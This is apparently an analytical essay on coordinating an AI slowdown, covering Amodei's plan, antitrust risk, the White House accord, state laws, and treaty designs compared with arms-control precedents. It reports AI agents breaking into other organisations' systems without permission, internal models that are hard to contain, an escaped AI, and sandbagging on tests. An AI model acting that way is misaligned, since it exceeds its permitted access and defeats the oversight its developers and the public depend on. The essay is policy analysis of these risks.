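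The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei wrote in September that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, and he was arguing for a slowdown when he made it. OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

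*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If the report is right, some OpenAI staff saw the danger but lacked the power to make the company act.

### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

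On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with government support where the law required it. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

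Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, responded favourably the same day. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown.

OpenAI's quick reply is some evidence for what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and competitive pressure leads others to copy it. But letting evaluators in slows a company only slightly. A company that stops training gives its rivals a chance to get ahead, and no rival committed in its reply to doing the same.

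### What embedded evaluators can see

Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

An evaluator inside a company could discover cheating much sooner than outsiders could, because the evaluator might see a training run begin, while outsiders may learn of it only when the company releases the model months later. But a rival learns of the cheating only if the evaluator is free to report it, and Anthropic kept much of METR's best evidence from the public.

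Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that AI evaluators lack, but they still sometimes fail. The main American bank regulator admitted in 2017 that its examiners at Wells Fargo had known since 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices. Until 2016, the regulator did not fine the bank for opening accounts without customers' permission. So even well-placed evaluators need a clear duty to report what they find, and someone outside the company must be able to act on it.

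### Who slowed down

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies known to have deliberately postponed a major training run after the September exchange. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted the 14-day waiting period described earlier. The delay slows Anthropic's progress, but by much less than the recent acceleration has sped it up. Its research continues in the meantime, and even if it stopped all research for six weeks and worked at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks.

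OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing until, in Altman's words, it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may ease pressure from investors, but it does not limit research. According to Basu, OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On 29 September it announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. The failed training runs and forced pauses that Parrack describes slowed OpenAI, but they do not show that it kept a promise to restrain itself.

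Neither Google nor Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, has announced a comparable delay. Chinese developers, who took no part in the September exchange, have not announced one either. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, though it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the United States, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

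The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement need not be written or spoken, but under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must show a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Companies may each decide independently to slow down, even at the same time and for similar reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a complaint must go beyond such parallel conduct and include facts that make an actual agreement plausible.

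The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government might need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs say this sequence shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

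An agreement to hold back technology can be illegal. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies were suppressing a safer technology, while the AI companies say they want to make theirs safer. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse the AI companies of faking their concerns.

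Good motives may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law, however. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would do better to argue that shared tests and standards improve competition by giving customers a safer product. That argument is stronger for a common test than for an agreed limit on the pace of development.

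The companies have other possible defences. Endorsing an essay is not a promise to follow it, and Lehane's talks may have been about testing or security. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, which was part of what Amodei was doing. The plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay appeared, so it is hard to see how the alleged pact could already have harmed them. The companies have also kept launching products, which would help them show that no slowdown has made subscriptions worse.

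If the companies agreed to slow down, the damages could be large. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that the agreement made their subscriptions worth 10% less for a year. Each would have lost $24. Because the Sherman Act triples damages, the companies would owe $720 million.

The case is at an early stage. The companies can ask the judge to dismiss it under *Twombly*, and if that fails, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the talks. Even a weak case might therefore make lawyers wary of letting their companies discuss the pace of research.

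### Waivers and safer ways to cooperate

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

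The terms of a slowdown determine whether it protects the leading companies. If only the leaders slow down, others have more time to catch up. But the leaders could protect themselves at the public's expense if they also write standards that every newcomer must meet. A narrow antitrust exemption could therefore let the largest developers agree on the speed of their research while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or entry requirements.

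Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but further negotiations followed. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. Many of the experts would welcome government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

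Such a letter would reassure companies that fear the Justice Department, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, while an exemption passed by Congress could. This matters for any agreement that limits speed, because subscribers are the most likely to complain that they are getting worse products.

Companies can do much without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They could, for example, share information about security flaws or develop common tests. Each company can also announce its own limits and let evaluators confirm them. This gives rivals some of the assurance that an agreement would, although the *Buist* plaintiffs are trying to use such announcements as evidence of a conspiracy.

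A law that limits everyone's speed would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey it are not making a deal with each other. Amodei's November legislative proposals include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures, and it describes four layers of control.

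| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's developers and operators | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
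| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thinks this is enough. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. There is a reasonable case for his view. Companies know their own systems better than any regulator does, and they can change a voluntary standard in weeks. The accord also includes Meta and xAI, so its basic controls apply to more than the companies that talk most about safety. Customers, investors and courts may also punish a company that breaks its word.

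Amodei signed too but called the accord only "a start", and the record since 2023 supports his view. The accord improves on the earlier White House promises by giving each company's board a specific role, but it does not specify who picks the auditor, whether anyone outside will see the results or what happens if a company ignores them. It also doesn't require a company to stop using a model that fails an audit, and a company could follow all four layers while still developing AI as fast as it can.

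A president's signature does not make it legal for the companies to agree on a slowdown. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that government officials had known about and approved their efforts to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The regular meetings that the accord calls for are therefore legally safest if the companies discuss tests and security but not the pace of research.

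### Whether state laws protect a cautious company

Three states have made some of the companies' voluntary promises compulsory.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
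| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws remove one disadvantage of caution. A company that publishes its safety plans and reports its accidents no longer has to fear that a large rival will save money and avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet. The Illinois audits could also show whether companies follow their policies, which outsiders have mostly had to guess.

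The greater disadvantage of caution is lost time, and the laws do little about that because they don't limit how fast a developer can train. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If racing ahead raised a trillion-dollar company's value by 1%, the company would gain $10 billion, or 10,000 times that fine.

California's law could discourage strict promises. It requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company that promises to stop at a specific danger level takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. Legislators could solve this by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. A framework could also legally include a clause that lets the company relax its commitments when its rivals do.

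Lawsuits by states may have more effect than these fines. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A large judgment would raise the cost of carelessness for every developer, but it would come after the harm, and OpenAI could still win. The pending California bill SB 27 would do more to protect a company that slows down, because the bill's quota and waiting period would also slow that company's largest American rivals.

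### Models that companies keep to themselves

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The report relies partly on unnamed employees, but it is consistent with the incidents the companies themselves have disclosed.

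Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some misuse and leave rivals with less to copy. But it might not slow the race, because a company can still use an unreleased model to speed up its research and build the next one. Outsiders would also see fewer of the failures that might lead them to demand tighter rules.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Only Anthropic's statement clearly goes beyond releases, and neither statement includes a date or a measurable limit. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state would then know more about the danger, but the law does not let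 it order a company to stop using a model.

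## Agreements between states: designs, diplomacy and precedents

American state laws can slow American companies but not developers in Beijing or Hangzhou. Limiting both would take an agreement between governments, and several groups have proposed one.

### Plan A

The most detailed design is Plan A, the subject of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The project recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. In its scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

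*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor to the project, explains the steps. The two governments first tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The project expects to find 98.5% of the chips this way. Training stops worldwide during the early stage, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*.

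In the early 2030s, companies start training again under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. At the 2035 pause, they keep the most capable AIs in sealed data centres and use them to study how to make later systems safe. If this work succeeds, around 2040 governments give AI systems the final say over a few decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Many people who favour the pause might reject that last step.

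If the deal collapses, each side can destroy or switch off the computing power the other has added since signing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. This arrangement would ease the problem that limits Gan's pause to about nineteen months, since a country that broke the deal would lose the chips it had gained during the pause. But it would keep any better algorithms, and a government planning to break the deal would first try to protect its chips or disable the off switches.

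The project estimates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A rough check gives a somewhat shorter time. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed uses half its compute for capability research. A secret programme that used all its chips for capability research would have 3% as much research compute as a country that used half of its chips for it. By the square-root rule, the programme would work 17% as fast, so 18 months of progress would take almost nine years. It would need less time if it could use research that the open projects publish.

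The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That would be $36 million to $358 million for a data centre as expensive as Colossus 2.

Supporters call the verification "trustless" because it is meant to work even if each side tries to cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that states would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power changes. The second objection is harder to answer. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race, but by the same reasoning the United States has a reason to refuse because it is ahead.

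### Plan S and the MIRI agreement

The AI Futures Project rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, because it expects the pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the great powers are worse. It also argues that a longer pause gives a secret programme more time to succeed.

The closest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a halt with no set end date, lasting until development can continue without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training and dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI.

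The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring for clusters larger than about 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. But if training becomes six times as efficient each year, in two years a run at the cap would match one that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

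This is the main practical disagreement between the two plans. The Plan A contributor fears that stopping the spread of better chips and algorithms would require authoritarian measures, and would rather use the available time to solve the safety problem. If that problem takes thirty years instead of ten, Plan A's timetable fails too, and its members would have to choose between restarting unsafely and adopting restrictions like MIRI's.

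### Conditional treaties and an international compute body

Under a conditional treaty, states agree in advance on measures that take effect only if specific danger signs appear. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed one in 2025. Auditors would examine developers above a compute threshold, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

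Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting international AI agreements before a crisis, because governments will have little time to negotiate during one. The draft would settle the main obligations and how to enforce them, but leave some parts adjustable to fit the crisis. States could also agree on red lines, such as an AI that helps design biological weapons. The 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases is a precedent, since a full American draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it.

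A government that doubts the danger loses little by signing a conditional treaty, because it expects never to have to stop. The weakness is that states might have too little time to stop once the treaty is triggered. In Gan's model, AI takes 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top. If the halfway point triggered the treaty, states would have three months. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, took ten months from signature to entry into force. A conditional treaty would therefore need ratification and working inspections before the trigger. A developer close to the trigger would also have a reason to make its AI perform badly in tests.

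An international body could instead control the compute. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would make one institution the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. In a variation described earlier, about 30% of members could halt a project. Inspection would be easier, since any large training cluster outside the body would be a violation, whatever it was computing. But the body would hold enormous power, and the leading countries would have to give up their own programmes.

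| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement | Conditional treaty | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Chips, training sites and capability | Large training runs and dangerous research | Development that crosses a red line | Advanced AI outside the body |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then other countries with AI programmes or chip industries | A coalition led by the United States and China | States that agree on the red lines | States that pool their compute |
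| What starts it | A deal, in 2029 in the scenario | Entry into force | An agreed danger sign | The founding of the body |
| Who inspects | Auditors from the rival country | A joint technical body | A network of safety institutes | The body itself |
| What follows a breach | Loss of chips added since the deal | Measures up to destroying hardware | Existing national and international penalties | Loss of access to AI and compute |
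| How it ends | A restart in 2040 | When development is safe | Depends on the final text | No planned end |

### Starting with narrow bans

Amodei would approach an agreement with China in steps, from bans on narrow uses of AI to a shared speed limit. On 23 September he asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

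The narrow bans are easier because neither government gains much by breaking them. A plague designed with AI could kill people in both countries, so the temptation to cheat is small and weak inspections might be enough. The temptation to break a speed limit is greater, because a country that did so secretly could win the race. Success with the narrow bans would give officials experience of working together, but it would be little evidence that a speed limit would hold.

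The AI Futures Project has also suggested a more gradual route. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but in its August proposal the project says it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad. The United States could tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones. This would reward China for restraint, which export controls currently don't do.

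### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held talks under President Trump shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026.

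During the visit, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

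On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release (summarised in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

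Those details matter because a hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A working channel would not change what either country gains by racing, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. For instance, China could use it to explain that an escaped AI, not its army, was attacking American computers.

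Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong rules that suppress the technology. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Human involvement would be very hard to verify, since an attack looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

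In public, China is more willing than the United States to discuss AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China is also seeking support from other countries and formed AI partnerships with 28 of them in July. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American request for talks as a sign that the United States feared losing its lead. None of this commits China to a limit on AI capability, and China has dismissed American calls to pace development.

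### Why enforceable terms may be out of reach

Chatham House thinks neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States has no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, which it currently prefers not to do. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

The institutions that might enforce an agreement are also weak. The United Nations usually can't override its members, and because it seeks consensus, its agreements tend to be only as strong as the most reluctant member will accept. Private companies own most of the technology and have far more money and expertise than regulators. Chatham House compares an estimated $527 billion of spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its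 AI Act. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is. Chatham House therefore expects a lasting system to emerge only after a crisis, if at all.

The American objection leaves out the main benefit of a treaty: it could also restrain China. The Chinese objection is strong against inspections that involve reading a model's files, but weaker against designs like Cankaya's, in which only a short pass or fail result leaves the owner's control. Those designs still need testing. The disagreement about danger is harder to resolve because a state that sees little risk gains little from mutual restraint, however good the inspections are.

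### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. Cheating would have been easy to recognise, because a state that ran a dangerous atomic plant on its own would have broken the rules whatever it said the plant was for. The permanent members of the Security Council could not have vetoed punishment.

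The plan failed over who would move first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

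An international compute body could fail for the same reason. China might have to hand over chips and admit inspectors while American companies still held the best models. Plan A partly avoids this problem because both countries declare their chips at the same time, but the country that is ahead still gives up more when both accept the same limit.

### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting an expensive race to build battleships. At the Washington conference of 1921, the American secretary of state proposed scrapping 66 ships that the three navies had built or were building. The resulting treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the countries mostly stopped building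 them for ten years.

The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in known shipyards, so a navy couldn't secretly double its fleet. It could still understate the size of a ship. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British confirmed that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit.

The limits on battleships held for over a decade, partly because they saved money. But navies put more effort into cruisers, whose number the treaty didn't limit, and a second treaty capped those in 1930. Japan increasingly resented its lower ratio and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The main limits expired at the end of 1936.

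A later treaty between Britain, France and the United States let them raise their limits if a country outside the treaty built larger ships. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building them, and the three countries raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clause kept them from falling behind, but it did nothing to stop Japan from building larger ships. Clauses that let AI companies relax their safeguards in response to competitors have the same weakness.

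### American and Soviet missiles

The first agreement on strategic missiles, signed in May 1972, froze land-based launchers at about 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission discussed suspicious cases in private.

The agreement limited launchers because they were easy to count, and both sides responded by putting more warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the largest Soviet missile could carry ten. Compute limits have a similar problem, since developers can get more capability from each chip.

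Later treaties covered more and allowed on-site inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors lived outside a missile factory in each country. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

States sometimes cheated on arms control treaties but rarely gained much by it. American satellites spotted a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A country that hid 50 extra warheads under New START would have added about 3% to its permitted arsenal, far too little to disarm a rival that could still retaliate. A small secret AI project might give a country a much larger advantage, because the AI could improve itself.

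These treaties lasted only while both governments wanted them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Introducing Plan A* treats this as a reason to finish, within a decade or two, the work that a pause is for.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

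The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its weapons programme under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its laboratories could pass as makers of vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

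This is a serious warning for any AI agreement that relies on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. If 30,000 employees had each had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of exposing it, the chance of at least one doing so would have been 95%. The actual chances must have been far lower for many years, because the state watched its scientists and divided the work so that few understood all of it.

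The case also weakens the argument for starting with a ban on AI bioweapons. Many states had decided that biological weapons were of little military use, and the United States had given up its own in 1969, but the Soviet Union still cheated. States tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose secrets about its defences and companies.

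### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful gases in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Governments later replaced this target with a complete phase-out, which industrial countries had to finish by 1996, except for essential uses.

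The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly to stay outside. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell CFCs to them, and they banned imports of some products containing CFCs. Suppose joining costs a country 2 units, and staying out costs it 5 units multiplied by the share of the world market inside the treaty. The country prefers to stay out while that share is below 40% and to join once it is higher. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first members knew they would not be acting alone. A fund helped poorer countries pay to comply, and every UN member eventually joined.

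Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. The protocol came closer to a self-stabilising arrangement than the other four cases because the discovery of a violation led to compliance rather than renewed competition.

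AI agreements could copy the trade rules by having members refuse to sell chips, memory and chip-making machines to countries that stay out. This would put strong pressure on a country that needs imports, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is building its own supply.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

A broad limit on AI might deprive patients of medicines, which limits on missiles and battleships did not. CFCs had civilian value too, but manufacturers could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell them. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that is equally capable and known to be safe. An agreement can reduce the loss by letting people keep using existing models, as MIRI proposes. But that also keeps the chips running, and they could be used for banned training, just as Soviet laboratories kept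 open for ordinary medical research could be used for weapons work.

Under arms control treaties, governments gave up missiles and warships that they owned. An AI agreement would mainly bind private companies, so each government would have to pass laws and enforce them against rich and influential firms. The limits on CFCs show that an agreement can work even when private companies own the industry. American CFC producers came to support international limits, partly because domestic rules alone would have helped their foreign competitors. AI companies that want to slow down but fear their rivals have a similar reason to support a treaty.

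AI also changes much faster than battleships did. A 35,000-ton limit on battleships was still meaningful after fourteen years, but a fixed compute threshold could lose most of its effect in two. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a listed gas without every country ratifying the change. Such a decision normally takes effect six months after members receive notice. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 60% in those six months, so an AI agreement would need to adjust faster or set its limits well below the danger level.

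By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control, and a government may not believe the warning signs until it is too late to act. Governments have agreed on a treaty despite uncertainty before. They signed the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, but before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused it. The treaty's first limits were modest, and governments tightened them as the evidence improved. This approach suits AI only if the early evidence comes from failures small enough to survive.

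An AI agreement could work with fewer countries than the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which eventually needed almost all of them. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power, so their governments could limit most frontier development, at least until training became cheap enough for others to catch up.
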